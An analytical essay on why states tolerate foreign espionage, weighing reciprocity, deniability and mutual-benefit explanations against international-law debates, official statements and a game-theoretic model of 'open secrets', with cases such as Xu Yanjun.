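# Why states tolerate each other's espionage: reciprocity, deniability and mutual benefit

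## What it means to tolerate espionage, and three explanations for it

Espionage is the secret collection of information by a state without the consent of the state that holds it. Every developed country and many poorer ones do it, and most of them make it a crime on their own soil. When the state being spied on (the target) catches a foreign spy, it usually jails or expels that person, complains to the state responsible (the sponsor), and then goes on trading and negotiating with it much as before. International law neither endorses espionage nor clearly forbids it, so the law alone does not explain the target's restraint. Scholars have offered three main explanations: targets spy too, secrecy lets both governments avoid a public quarrel, and knowing more about a rival makes war by mistake less likely. All three may be partly true, but they are easy to state so loosely that no evidence could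 count against them, so it matters what each one predicts.

### Espionage, covert action and sabotage

Lawyers define espionage differently. Baker (2003), in *Tolerance of International Espionage*, borrows a narrow definition: a government orders the deceitful collection of information, and people carry it out without the target's permission. This leaves out satellites and other remote sensors, the "national technical means" that several arms control treaties expressly let states use to check each other's compliance. It also leaves out much hacking, which is too large a part of modern spying to ignore. Under a wider definition that includes hacking, copying a ministry's files remotely is espionage, just as photographing them in person is. Satellites are a borderline case because states know they are overhead but aren't asked to approve each picture.

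Covert action is a secret operation meant to change events abroad, such as arming rebels or funding a political party. Sabotage is the kind of covert action that destroys or disables things. American law separates covert action from espionage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, the statute covers activities meant to influence conditions in other countries while the US role stays hidden, with an exception for intelligence collection.

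Targets treat sabotage differently from espionage, which on its own seldom leads them to close the sponsor's consulates. Poland closed Russia's consulate in Poznań in 2024 over a campaign of sabotage and cyberwarfare. It closed the one in Kraków in May 2025, after concluding that Moscow was behind a large fire in Warsaw, and ordered the last one shut that November after sabotage on a railway line, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland to close last Russian consulate in response to train line sabotage* (2025). Russia responded to the Poznań closure by shutting the Polish consulate in St Petersburg, according to gov.pl's *Polish Consulate General in Saint Petersburg closes down after 52 years* (2025).

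Espionage is easier to distinguish from sabotage in theory than in practice, because the same break-in to a computer network can be used to copy files or to wreck the machines later. A target that finds the intruder often cannot tell which the sponsor intended.

### What a tolerant target does and does not do

A state tolerates espionage when it chooses to keep its response to the sponsoring state small, even while it hunts and jails individual spies. It can arrest and try spies who are its own citizens or foreigners without diplomatic immunity, and it can expel diplomats, whom it may not prosecute. But it does not use force against the sponsoring state, impose lasting sanctions on it or break off relations.

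In a typical case, Austria expelled four Russian diplomats in October 2026 whom it accused of spying, bringing the number expelled since 2020 to eighteen, according to ABC News' *Austria expels 4 Russian diplomats linked to espionage, official says* (2026). In May it had expelled three embassy employees over antennas on Russian diplomatic buildings, which reportedly intercepted the satellite internet traffic of international organisations in Vienna. Austria's foreign ministry used the stock phrase about activities incompatible with diplomatic status, and a Russian deputy minister promised a response. A month later Cyprus expelled two Russian diplomats. The public first heard of it from a local television channel, according to The Insider's *Cyprus expels two Russian diplomats suspected of espionage* (2026).

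Taylor (2025), in *Bilateral consequences of compromised intelligence operations, 1985-2020*, graded 174 exposed operations by the damage each did to relations between sponsor and target. A minor outcome meant a few expulsions, a perfunctory protest and a return to normal within days or weeks. A significant one meant expulsions beyond the people involved, sanctions on particular people or groups, and a recovery that took months. A critical one meant mass expulsions, closed facilities and years of damage, and a catastrophic one meant something like a change of alliance or a war. Tolerance corresponds roughly to the two lowest grades, negligible and minor, which covered 148 of the cases. Sixteen were significant, ten were critical and none was catastrophic.

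Taylor could count only cases that became public, and he notes that governments very often settle such matters privately or ignore them. His count therefore probably makes targets look harsher than they are, since a response nobody noticed is unlikely to have been severe. On the other hand, he left out American and Soviet cases from the Cold War, and the grades rest on his own judgement. He also combined espionage with covert action, though more than 98 percent of ordinary human spying cases were graded minor or negligible, compared with about a third of cases of covert action and interference. Electronic spying is harder to assess because small interceptions rarely make the news, so the known cases tend to be serious.

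The ten critical cases suggest roughly where tolerance stops. Most involved something other than collecting intelligence, such as France's sinking of the protest ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand, or Russia's attempt to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. Three did involve collection, and in two of those the target was a national leader. The United States had monitored the German chancellor's communications, and Australia the Indonesian president's. But spying on a leader doesn't always provoke a strong response. Mexico's was muted after it learned of American surveillance of its newly elected president. An article in a CIA journal proposes that governments announce their limits in advance. They could signal that hacking a military network is "undesirable but expected", and that stealing test data from a virology lab is intolerable.

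Tolerating espionage also doesn't mean approving of it. Lubin (2020) argues in *The Liberty to Spy* that states are at liberty to spy but that nobody has a duty to put up with it. A state can therefore relentlessly hunt another state's spies and still sign treaties with it without contradicting itself.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

According to the reciprocity explanation, states keep their responses small because they spy too and would suffer if everyone retaliated. The lawyer Julius Stone wrote in the early 1960s of a "system of reciprocally tolerated espionage". After Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed in 2013 how widely the United States listened in on friendly governments, the former French foreign minister Bernard Kouchner responded, "we eavesdrop too." Steven Ratner, a professor of international law interviewed by Michigan Law,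 says that states generally avoid calling out others because they might want to do the same. Miller, in *Espionage*, treats reciprocity as a moral principle for spying, which is different from a reason why states hold back.

Reciprocity can explain tolerance only if the target expects to go on spying, values what it collects, and believes it would lose some of that by responding harshly. Tolerance should therefore weaken when one side loses far more than it gains. Robert Jervis argued more generally in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that rivals cooperate more readily when being exploited does them little harm. Kouchner's remark is somewhat puzzling on this account. He went on to say that France lacked America's means and was jealous of them, so he was shrugging off an exchange in which France came out behind. The imbalance may have been too small to matter, or he may have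 had reasons other than reciprocity for tolerating it.

According to the deniability explanation, secrecy makes restraint possible because it spares both governments public pressure to retaliate. This explanation comes mainly from the political scientist Austin Carson's work on war. In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), he used the Korean War to argue that secrecy helps adversaries keep a conflict limited. According to a review in Lawfare, his later book *Secret Wars* describes rival powers that knew of each other's secret operations and tacitly helped to hide them. In *Spies in a Barrel*, bin Oslan and Johnson (2024) use a formal model to apply the idea to peacetime spying. They call the result an "open secret", an activity that both governments know about and neither acknowledges in public.

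If deniability explains tolerance, a target should react more strongly to spying exposed in public than to the same spying known in private. One of Taylor's cases fits this closely. In 2004 Chinese agents coerced a Japanese code clerk in Shanghai, who killed himself. The Japanese government ignored the matter until the press revealed it, then took action against China. But Taylor regards such cases as isolated. Heavy, lasting press coverage accompanied 83 percent of his critical and significant cases and only 10 percent of the rest, yet he thinks the quarrels mostly caused the coverage. Comparing publicized cases with quiet ones therefore proves little unless the spying itself was the same in both.

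According to the mutual-benefit explanation, states tolerate each other's spying because it gives both sides information that makes war by mistake less likely. Baker argues that espionage lets governments check that their neighbours are keeping agreements and warns them of attack, which makes them more willing to cooperate. Early and Gartzke, writing for the Lowy Institute, make a similar case for satellites. They argue that surprise attacks are harder to mount under observation, and that the spread of reconnaissance from space appears to have made the world more peaceful.

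Not all information is calming, though. Stone thought spying with a "red-light function" was worth embracing and spying with a "green-light function" was destructive. Israel launched the Six-Day War of 1967 partly because it had excellent intelligence on the Arab armies, according to an essay in Engelsberg Ideas. So if the mutual benefit explanation is right, states should leave alone, or even protect, collection that reassures, and resist collection that reveals a chance to attack. This prediction is hard to apply because the same photograph of an airfield can show both that no attack is coming and where to drop bombs. States also go to great lengths to camouflage themselves from distant observers whose watching supposedly benefits them, as the same essay notes. Finally, satellites might well have prevented wars, but governments may have tolerated them for other reasons.

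Two ideas from the study of war explain why the same act of intelligence collection can calm one target and frighten another. The first is the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe. They arm in response, the first state sees its fears confirmed, and two governments that wanted only to be secure end up in an arms race. Spying can make this worse because preparing to steal a secret often looks like preparing to attack. The second is preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later and is made before any threat is imminent. Espionage can remove the reason to strike by showing that a rival's weapons programme is years behind, or it can show that the programme is nearly finished and where the factory is. This information also becomes outdated, which gives the state that holds it a reason to act soon.

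### Two plainer accounts

Restraint might need no special theory, because the target may be as angry as it sounds but have no response that would do it more good than harm. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the United States had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, a long campaign of hacking against telecommunications companies. The aim was to protect a trade truce, according to NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025). Axios (2025), in *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda*, also interpreted the decision as putting trade with Beijing ahead of punishing its spies. This explanation is close to reciprocity, since in both the target would lose too much by retaliating. Under reciprocity, however, the target fears losing its own spying, whereas in the Salt Typhoon case it feared losing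 trade.

If targets hold back because retaliating would hurt them, they should retaliate whenever it would do them little harm, and strong states should be hard on weak sponsors. But in Taylor's data, outcomes were significant or worse in 10.3 percent of cases where the target was the more powerful side, and in 15.7 percent where it was the weaker. This is only weak evidence against the account, because the United States is the target in many of those cases and Taylor finds it unusually tolerant.

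The other simple explanation is that spying does little harm. Austrian law punishes foreign espionage only when it targets Austrian interests, which suggests that Austria does not much mind other countries spying on each other there. If this explanation is right, a state's response should depend on the damage, regardless of who else spies or who knows about it. Taylor's cases partly support this. Some of the pure collection cases rated more serious than minor were very large thefts, including the hack of the US government's personnel office that came to light in 2015 and the work of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Russia. But Taylor gave both a rating that means relations recover within months, which is a mild result if harm alone determines the response.

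### One caught spy, five readings

Suppose a country's security service catches a defence ministry clerk selling air-defence plans to a second secretary at a neighbour's embassy. The clerk gets twelve years in prison. The second secretary goes home within two days, and the neighbour expels a diplomat in return. Three weeks later the two governments sign a fishing agreement they have been negotiating all year.

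Suppose a state tries a spy for passing missile plans to a neighbour but does not retaliate against the neighbour. Reciprocity fits if the target has its own agent in the neighbour's general staff and wants to keep him there. Deniability fits if the court sat in private and no journalist asked the minister how he would respond. Mutual benefit fits if the target's generals were content for the neighbour to learn that the missiles are short-range and cannot reach its cities. But the target may also buy most of its gas from the neighbour and have been unable to respond without risking its supply. Or the plans may have been for a system due to be scrapped in the spring, so the theft did almost no damage. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the public record would look the same whichever were true.

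We can tell these explanations apart when one fact changes and the others stay the same. If the target finds another gas supplier and its next response is much harsher, cost probably held it back before. If it turns harsh after losing its own agent, that points to reciprocity. If it has known everything in the story for a month but cancels the fishing agreement the day the story reaches the front page, deniability explains the change and the other four accounts do not.

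## Law and official statements: what states forbid, permit and leave unsaid

Nearly every state criminalizes spying against it, but no general treaty forbids states to spy on each other. The laws of war, which apply only between parties to a war, define who counts as a spy and guarantee captured spies a trial. In peacetime, a state can imprison a foreign agent it catches, but no treaty on espionage settles what the government that sent him owes the state he spied on.

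The legal status of spying matters to tolerance because it affects how the target may respond. A state that has suffered an unlawful act may generally suspend some obligation of its own towards the offender, such as a duty under a trade agreement. If the act was merely unfriendly, the state may take only steps that were already open to it, such as expelling diplomats or cancelling a visit. Legal limits alone do not explain why targets respond mildly, because they hardly ever break off diplomatic relations over spying, though any state may lawfully do so.

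### Wright, Stone and their successors

The best-known legal exchange followed the U-2 affair of May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over their territory and Washington admitted to the flights. The American Society of International Law discussed the subject at a regional meeting in 1961, and a volume of essays came out the next year. In it, Quincy Wright argued that peacetime spying is illegal intervention because it violates every state's duty to respect the territorial integrity and political independence of others. He knew that states spied all the time, but Baker reports that, in Wright's view, a common practice creates no legal rule when a "sense of wrong" accompanies it.

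Julius Stone took the opposite view, that the law as it stood gave no sufficient ground for saying that states may not spy in peacetime. Terry (2020), in *The Riddle of the Sands*, traces this position to the Lotus principle, from a 1927 judgment by the Permanent Court of International Justice about a collision between a French ship and a Turkish one. The court held that nobody may presume restrictions on a state's freedom, which must come from treaties or established custom. Since neither contains a rule against espionage, the argument goes, states may spy. A third contributor, Richard Falk, wrote that spying had "the peculiar quality of being tolerated but illegal".

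No international court has settled whether spying is lawful. Iran tried to justify the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by alleging that the embassy had been a base for spies. In 1980 the International Court of Justice found that Iran had not substantiated the allegation and that it would not have excused the hostage-taking anyway, so the court did not have to rule on spying itself.

Lawyers are still divided roughly as they were in 1962. Radsan (2007), a former CIA lawyer, surveyed the literature in *The Unresolved Equation of Espionage and International Law* and concluded that espionage is neither legal nor illegal and that scholars should move on. Terry thinks the general question hinders analysis and would instead ask whether each act broke an ordinary rule of international law. An agent who works for his government on foreign soil without permission infringes the other state's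 sovereignty, so on Terry's account most peacetime spying is unlawful. Pereira and da Silva (2025), in *The Legality of International Espionage Based on the Nature of the Target*, rely on the Lotus principle and find spying lawful unless diplomats are the spies or the targets.

Diplomatic law is awkward for the view that states tolerate spying because they believe it is legal, since the spying that the law prohibits most clearly draws the mildest and most routine response. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, diplomats must obey local law, and their hosts may not search an embassy or intercept its correspondence. This is about as clear as the law on peacetime spying gets. Yet governments routinely post intelligence officers to their embassies under diplomatic cover, and a state that catches one usually just sends him home. The convention provides for that remedy, and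 in the Tehran case the International Court of Justice treated diplomatic law as having its own complete means of dealing with such abuses.

### A liberty that nobody has to respect

Radsan objects to Stone's side that if spying were truly legal, no state should prosecute spies, yet every state does. Lubin's view is that states are at liberty to spy, though nobody has to put up with it. This answers the objection by using a distinction drawn by the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Other people have a duty to respect a claim-right, whereas someone with a liberty merely has no duty to refrain, and others remain free to interfere. Lubin borrows the example of a man smoking in the street. The law doesn't forbid him to smoke, but it doesn't forbid his neighbour to make fun of him until he stops. Similarly, one state is free to spy on another, and the target is free to prosecute the spies.

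Lubin derives this liberty from other things that states have a right or a duty to do. They may defend themselves against attack, which is difficult without warning. They have to bring evidence to the UN Security Council, which has no intelligence service of its own. In war, their commanders must check that a target is military, and much of the information they need has to be collected in peacetime. His best example is the archive of nuclear documents that Israeli agents stole from Iran. When Israel's prime minister displayed it in 2018, Iranian officials called the display a prearranged show, but according to Lubin they did not challenge the legality of the operation. International nuclear inspectors welcomed the chance to read the documents.

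He accepts two purposes for peacetime spying, national security and the improvement of international stability and cooperation. He also thinks states can abuse the liberty to spy, and he lists four abuses: spying to serve a leader's personal interests, to help commit another breach of international law, to benefit companies, and to exploit a former colonial relationship. This looks more like a proposal than a description of what governments accept. "National security" can also be stretched to cover commercial theft, since a government that steals a gas turbine design can say its navy needs it.

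In 2013 Angela Merkel responded to American monitoring of her phone by saying that spying among friends was "simply not done". Two years later it emerged that Germany's foreign intelligence service had spied on European ministries and companies at the request of the US National Security Agency, and had also spied on the Vatican. Lubin sees this as a working custom rather than hypocrisy, with each government using its liberty to spy and its victims using theirs to complain. He may be right, but the same liberty would also have allowed Germany to say nothing, or to expel every American diplomat in Berlin. Lubin's account describes tolerance well but does little to explain why targets so often respond mildly.

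### Whether silence can make law

Without a treaty, a liberty to spy would have to rest on customary international law. Custom forms when states generally do something in the belief that they have a legal right or duty to do it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. In *Out of the Legal Wilderness*, Navarrete and Buchan (2019) argue that espionage meets neither requirement. They argue that secret acts don't count as practice because other states have had no opportunity to accept or reject them.

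States that spy almost never claim a right to do so. They deny the operation, refuse to comment or plead a mistake. China denied any part in the break-in to Google's servers that came to light in 2010. When Indonesia complained of Australian spying in 2013, Australia's prime minister said his government never discussed specific intelligence matters. When a Soviet submarine ran aground in a restricted part of Sweden's waters in 1981, Moscow said it had strayed off course in poor visibility during a training cruise.

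States have rarely admitted to espionage openly, and the most famous admission went badly. In May 1960 the US secretary of state, Christian Herter, defended the U-2 flights as protection against surprise attack. Poland's delegate told the Security Council that a great power had turned a violation of international law into official policy. The United States gave up flying spy planes through other countries' airspace, and Herter conceded to a Senate committee that "all espionage is a violation of sovereignty". According to Terry, Harold Macmillan, Britain's prime minister during the affair, also described espionage as contrary to international law. The United States and Britain both continued to spy.

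The best opposing argument is based on how targets behave. Michael Schmitt, who edited a leading manual on the law of cyber operations, finds the practice of copying data so widespread, and "the condemnation on the basis of international law so muted", that he doubts it violates sovereignty. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Why Silence Isn’t (Always) Golden* (2019) quotes him but disagrees, because silence counts as acceptance only when a state was in a position to react, and the victim of a secret operation often doesn't know about it.

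That answer works for spying nobody has found, but not for spying the target knows about, which is the only kind it can be said to tolerate. Navarrete and Buchan argue that in those cases targets do sometimes invoke the law. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil told the UN General Assembly that American surveillance breached international law. Several other South American governments protested that it violated their sovereignty, and Indonesia said that surveillance abroad was unlawful. These protests count against Schmitt, though they followed an unusually large and embarrassing leak.

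Stone offered a different account of why governments say so little. He compared spying to the situation between friends when one has done something that it "isn't really any use for them to talk" about. He thought governments were silent out of awkwardness, not guilt. Navarrete and Buchan reply that states talk quite freely about spying when they are sure it is lawful. Britain told the Security Council in 1960 that reconnaissance from international airspace was permissible. In 2017, after a Russian spy ship appeared off the East Coast, an American coast guard captain described the passage of Russian vessels through international waters as legitimate and lawful.

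This is a clever comparison, but legal doubt isn't the only difference between the two kinds of spying. A government can defend a ship off the coast without giving anything away, because everyone can see it, but to defend a microphone in an embassy wall it would have to admit that the microphone was there. We would therefore expect the same pattern of speech and silence if governments were trying to preserve deniability.

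Domestic law doesn't settle whether governments believe spying is lawful under international law either, because legislators can authorise it without deciding that question, as Canada's apparently did. In 2008 Canada's intelligence service asked a federal court for a warrant to spy abroad, arguing that custom permitted it, but the court was not persuaded. Parliament later authorised such work "without regard to any other law, including that of any foreign state". Opposition members objected that this contradicted international law, and Navarrete and Buchan found nobody in the debates who disputed this.

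### Why nobody has written the treaty

Baker thinks international law is right to leave espionage alone, because states need it to reach agreements they could not otherwise trust. He points to weaknesses in the open methods of checking compliance. Inspectors often come on an agreed schedule, which gives a cheat time to hide evidence. Governments can work out when satellites will pass overhead, and India used that knowledge to hide its preparations for a nuclear test. Satellite images also can't show the inside of a closed building or a minister's intentions. Governments can also falsify the records and inventories they give each other as assurances. Baker doubts that a state would stake its security on these methods alone. Spying gives it some chance of catching a cheat, and when its spies confirm that the assurances were true, it has more reason to trust the next set.

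He argues that spying helps before an agreement too, because a government that understands what the other side wants is more willing to negotiate. But a government that knows the other side's minimum terms can also use that knowledge to avoid offering more. Timor-Leste accused Australia of having bugged its cabinet offices in 2004, while the two countries were negotiating over oil and gas under the sea between them, and later went to arbitration to have the resulting treaty annulled.

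A larger gap in the argument is that Baker shows how spying can help both sides, but not that either side tolerates it for that reason. A target benefits if it is keeping its promises and wants its rival to know it, but loses if it is cheating or if the same spying exposes unrelated secrets. Baker's account holds only if the target cares more about being believed than about everything else a spy might find.

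Kapp (2007), in *Spying for Peace*, a master's paper at the University of Chicago, asks why governments that protest loudly at being spied on have not agreed to stop. He gives five reasons:

- Nobody could enforce a ban. Spying is secret, so a year without arrests might only mean that the spies had been careful.
- Cooperation lasts when the parties value their future dealings enough to fear retaliation, a condition that the political scientist Robert Axelrod called the shadow of the future. Kapp thinks that this shadow would be short, because no state would believe that its rivals had suddenly given up something so useful.
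- A state that kept its word while the others cheated would put its own security at risk.
- Strong states would lose more than weak ones. They can afford to spy all over the world, while a poor state may manage only its neighbours.
- States recognise that secrecy about intentions breeds fear, and so they put up with some relatively harmless spying on themselves.

Kapp considers the last reason the most important but has the least evidence for it. The other four would keep states from signing a ban even if every state hated being spied on and saw no benefit in it. To show that states value being watched, he cites President Eisenhower's 1955 offer to let each side photograph the other from the air, and a later offer to exchange ground observers. But these were proposals for open inspection, and the Soviet Union turned them down. As the more open society, the United States also had more to learn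 from such an exchange than to reveal.

He also goes too far when he writes that no state ever proposed a curb on espionage. In 1962 the Soviet Union submitted a draft UN declaration against spying from satellites, a practice that arms control treaties later protected. Some scholars believe that the English-speaking allies known as the Five Eyes agreed to limit espionage against one another, and that the members of the Warsaw Pact did too. If so, the obstacles to such agreements are smaller between governments that already trust each other, though these governments also have less need to spy on each other.

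### Lines that states have drawn

States have been most explicit about commercial theft. The United States spies for its own security but has long insisted that stealing foreign companies' secrets to help domestic ones is different. In 2014 it charged five Chinese military hackers with spying on American corporations for commercial advantage. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The G20 group of large economies adopted similar wording that November.

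The two presidents' wording still allowed a government to hack ministries, armies and even private companies, provided it wanted the information for itself and not to help its own businesses. Whether it kept its promise depended on its intentions, which a victim can only guess at, since an air force and an aircraft manufacturer may want the same stolen drawings. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the commitment. Judging intent is also difficult in disputes over AI secrets.

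The line also suited the United States, which had pushed hardest for it. Terry points out that the country has itself faced accusations of economic spying. He adds that some scholars who defend espionage in general want new rules against cyber espionage, to which the West seems to feel more vulnerable. He also quotes the law professor Matthew Waxman, who suggested that American planners may hesitate to draw boundaries that would limit their own access to other countries' systems. This is roughly what the reciprocity explanation predicts, since Washington tried to stop the kind of spying in which it had most to lose while leaving itself free to continue the kinds it did best.

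Obama had already made a narrower promise in 2014, that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close friends and allies unless there was a compelling national security purpose. Navarrete and Buchan note that it is unclear whether he was appealing to law. He gave up very little, because the United States would decide for itself what was compelling.

Governments have begun to publish legal positions on hacking in general, and these conflict. Canada stated in 2022 that some cyber activities, including espionage, do not breach territorial sovereignty. The African Union's 2024 common position treats any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems on another's territory as unlawful, however slight the effects. The positions may differ because states with strong intelligence services prefer permissive rules and states that are mostly targets prefer strict ones, but two documents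 are too few to establish that.

### "We do it too"

Some officials have excused a rival's spying by saying that their own state does the same. The former French foreign minister who shrugged off American surveillance in 2013 was one of them. Another was James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence. He said in 2015 that one had to salute the Chinese for hacking the US government's personnel office, and that American intelligence would not have hesitated given the same opportunity. When President Donald Trump was asked about Chinese hacking and intellectual property theft in a Fox News interview in June 2025, he replied that the United States did such things to China too, and that this was how the world worked. His answer ignored the distinction that Obama had spent years trying to establish.

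Lawyers call this argument *tu quoque*, or "you too". A 1999 US Defense Department memorandum suggested that it might help explain why international law has no strong sanctions against peacetime spying, since a nation has no standing to complain about something it does itself. In the Security Council debate on the U-2, one speaker said that the Soviet Union was certainly not the country "to cast the first stone". In the same dispute, the United States cited about 360 convictions of Soviet spies around the world.

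The philosopher Seumas Miller turns this idea into a moral principle. He holds that espionage typically does harm but can be less wrong when it is reciprocal, so a state that spies on its rival has less of a grievance when the rival spies back. His principle concerns how much blame a state deserves for spying, and whether reciprocity explains why states tolerate espionage is a separate question. A government might think its rival's spying entirely wicked and still say nothing, for fear of losing its own network in the rival's capital. Or it might accept that it has no right to complain and retaliate anyway to win votes.

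The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If officials hold back because they feel they have no moral standing, their own past spying should restrain them even after they have lost every agent. If they hold back to protect their spying, restraint should end when there is nothing left to protect. Remarks such as Clapper's and Trump's don't help us choose between the two, because "we do it too" is a natural thing to say in either case. It is also convenient when a government has decided to do nothing for some other reason. Trump, for example, was speaking during a trade dispute with China that he wanted to settle.

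Official legal advice, like a television interview, is a limited guide to motive. In a 2009 legal opinion cited by Navarrete and Buchan, Swiss government lawyers observed that states generally don't respond to espionage with reprisals and treat it as a hostile act rather than an unlawful one. The lawyers were describing how governments behave in order to work out what the law was, so they had no need to ask why a particular foreign minister had decided that two expulsions were enough.

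## Game theory: when ignoring a rival's spies pays, and when spying prevents war

Game-theoretic models of tolerance avoid the ambiguity of official statements because they don't use them. A modeler has to specify what each government gains and loses from each choice, and can then work out when restraint would benefit them. The model makes it easier to notice when an argument depends on an unstated assumption, but it isn't evidence of how any real government behaves.

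### Letting spies swim

Bin Oslan and Johnson's model of peacetime spying (*Journal of Theoretical Politics*, online December 2025, in print April 2026) has two states with two players each: a case officer, who spies on the other state, and a leader, who decides what to do when he discovers the other state's spying.

In the game in their August 2024 manuscript, each officer chooses how much to spy in every period, a number x from 0 to 1. He steals x, the rival leader loses x, and x is also the probability that the rival leader discovers the spying in that period. An officer who chooses 0.2 goes undetected four times in five, while one who chooses 1 steals everything and is certain to be discovered.

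A leader who discovers a spy can act against him or ignore him. Acting against him ends the game, stopping the spying in both directions and ending the good relationship. Ignoring him brings the leader a benefit α, also between 0 and 1, which represents trade and whatever else an open quarrel would have put at risk. All the players discount the future, so a gain in the next period is worth only a fraction δ of the same gain today. More far-sighted players have a higher δ.

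Take a leader who has just discovered spying at level x and expects it to continue at that level. He has already lost x in the current period whatever he does. Reeling the spy in brings him nothing more. Letting him swim brings α now, but in each later period the leader loses x again, with a probability x of making another discovery and collecting another α. On average that is a loss of x(1 − α) per period, and all the later periods together cost him δx(1 − α)/(1 − δ) in today's terms. He'll put up with the spying as long as α is at least that large, so the most he will tolerate is

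x⋆ = α(1 − δ) / [δ(1 − α)]

The officer can work this out too. He can spy at x⋆ indefinitely, which is worth x⋆/(1 − δ) to him, or he can steal everything at once, which is worth 1 and ends the game. He does better by staying at the limit when

δ ≤ α/(1 − α)

If this holds on both sides, there is an equilibrium (no player gains by changing course alone) in which the officers stay within the limit and the leaders ignore the spying.

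With α at 0.4 and δ at 0.6, for example, the leader tolerates spying up to 0.44. An officer who stays at that limit earns 1.11 over time, compared with 1 for stealing everything, so he holds back and the arrangement lasts. If α falls to 0.3, the limit drops to 0.29 and holding back earns the officer only 0.71, so he steals all he can and the leader shuts everything down.

Tolerance depends heavily on what the relationship is worth. Once α reaches 0.5, tolerance survives no matter how patient or impatient the players are. Bin Oslan and Johnson conclude that open secrets should be more common between friends than between enemies, because friends have more to lose from a quarrel and so more reason to hide each other's spying from everyone else.

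### Why far-sighted leaders tolerate less

Patience reduces tolerance in this model. With α at 0.4, the limit is 0.67 when δ is 0.5, but only 0.07 when δ is 0.9. Letting a spy go avoids a quarrel immediately, while the losses accumulate over years, so a leader who cares about later years is less willing to do it. A patient officer is more willing to spy modestly for a long time, which has the opposite effect, but the limit shrinks too quickly for this to compensate. Bin Oslan and Johnson call the result slightly unintuitive.

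It also depends on the odd assumption that a leader receives α only in periods when he has caught a spy and let him go. That makes sense if α stands for the benefit of avoiding a scandal, but if it stands for trade, he should receive it every year that relations stay good, whether or not anyone has caught a spy.

If the leader receives α in every period, the limit becomes α/δ. It still falls as leaders become more patient, but gently. With α at 0.4 and δ at 0.9, the leader tolerates 0.44 instead of 0.07. The officer now stays within the limit whenever α is at least δ(1 − δ), which never exceeds 0.25, so tolerance would survive at any level of patience for both values of α in the example above. The finding that far-sighted leaders tolerate somewhat less spying therefore looks fairly robust, but the finding that their tolerance collapses does not.

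### Angry publics, punished spies and moles

bin Oslan and Johnson add public anger by making a leader pay a penalty γ whenever the other side discovers his own officer abroad. The limit becomes α(1 − δ)/[δ(1 − α) + γ], and tolerance now requires δ to be no more than (α − γ)/(1 − α). With α at 0.4, δ at 0.6 and γ at only 0.1, that maximum is 0.5 and the arrangement breaks down. Each further period of mutual spying brings the risk of another embarrassment, so the leader has less reason to keep it going. If the public admires its spies, γ is negative and tolerance gets easier. They think modern Russia is like this.

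In the model, voters are angry at their own government for getting caught spying, whereas the deniability explanation concerns their anger at a foreign government for spying on them.

A closer equivalent is the loss a leader suffers from looking weak when everyone knows he let a spy go, which is subtracted from α, the value of the relationship. A loss of 0.1 lowers an α of 0.4 to 0.3, and he no longer tolerates the spying. If his α were 0.8, the same loss would lower it to 0.7 and he would still tolerate it. If that's right, publicity should matter a lot for targets already close to retaliating and very little for a target that depends heavily on the sponsor.

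The manuscript also compares two ways to punish spies. Punishment imposes a penalty β on the officer and an equal loss on the punishing leader, since prosecutions and expulsions have downsides for him too. Under one policy, a leader punishes every spy he discovers and continues the relationship, which is close to what governments do. Under the other, he punishes only when he reels the spy in.

The paper finds that routine punishment leaves leaders better off and on that basis recommends clear, regularly enforced laws against spies. Its algebra doesn't support this. Under routine punishment, tolerance requires δ to be no more than α/(1 − α + β), which gets harder to satisfy as the penalty β grows. In the example where tolerance fails, with α at 0.3 and δ at 0.6, restoring it would require a penalty of −0.2, which means the leader would have to give spies a bonus.

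An officer who steals everything is certain to face the penalty, and one who spies at 0.3 faces it 30 percent of the time. On average, the penalty takes the same proportion of each one's gains, so it gives an officer no reason to be cautious. The leader also loses β each time, which makes the relationship less attractive to him. The abstract lists egregious punishment among the things that make escalation harder to avoid, which fits the formulas better than the recommendation does.

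Punishing only the spies that a leader reels in works much better. With α at 0.3 and δ at 0.6, a penalty of about 0.085 is enough to restore tolerance, because an officer can avoid it by staying within the limit. The leader is also penalized if he reels in, which makes him more reluctant to do so and raises the limit from 0.29 to 0.37. It is doubtful how far any of this applies to real spies, because it relies on the chance of getting caught rising exactly in step with the amount stolen, whereas a well-placed clerk with a camera may steal a great deal at little risk.

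A leader who knows that a mole in his own service is selling secrets gets less out of the relationship, so he tolerates less spying by the rival. In the original example, with α at 0.4 and δ at 0.6, a leak worth 0.1 on one side is enough to end tolerance. But the mole profits as long as the relationship lasts, so he has a reason not to provoke a breakdown.

### Xu Yanjun

The model's main real-world example is Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who targeted American aviation companies and cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation. In June 2017, at Xu's invitation, the engineer took sensitive material to China and lectured at a university in Nanjing without the company's permission. This set off an American counterintelligence investigation that led to Xu's arrest in Belgium. In November 2021 he became the first Chinese intelligence officer to be extradited to the United States, tried and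 convicted of espionage. He was sentenced to twenty years in prison.

bin Oslan and Johnson suggest that Xu was too greedy and too sloppy. The aviation secrets were too valuable to ignore, and he left too many clues. On their reading, the United States punished him but let the rest of China's spying swim, because trade with China was worth too much. They quote Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, who thought it alarmist to assume that China simply wanted to eliminate competition and warned that the assumption would lead to self-defeating policies.

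That is a plausible reading, but the case doesn't really test the model, because nobody measured α or the amount of spying beforehand. Had Washington cut off trade, the same model would have fit that outcome too, with a smaller α or a larger theft. The basic game also gives a leader only two choices, to ignore the spying or to end the relationship, and the United States did neither. A more informative test would compare targets that trade a great deal with the sponsor to targets that trade very little, and check whether similar thefts provoke different responses.

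### When retaliation costs both sides their spies

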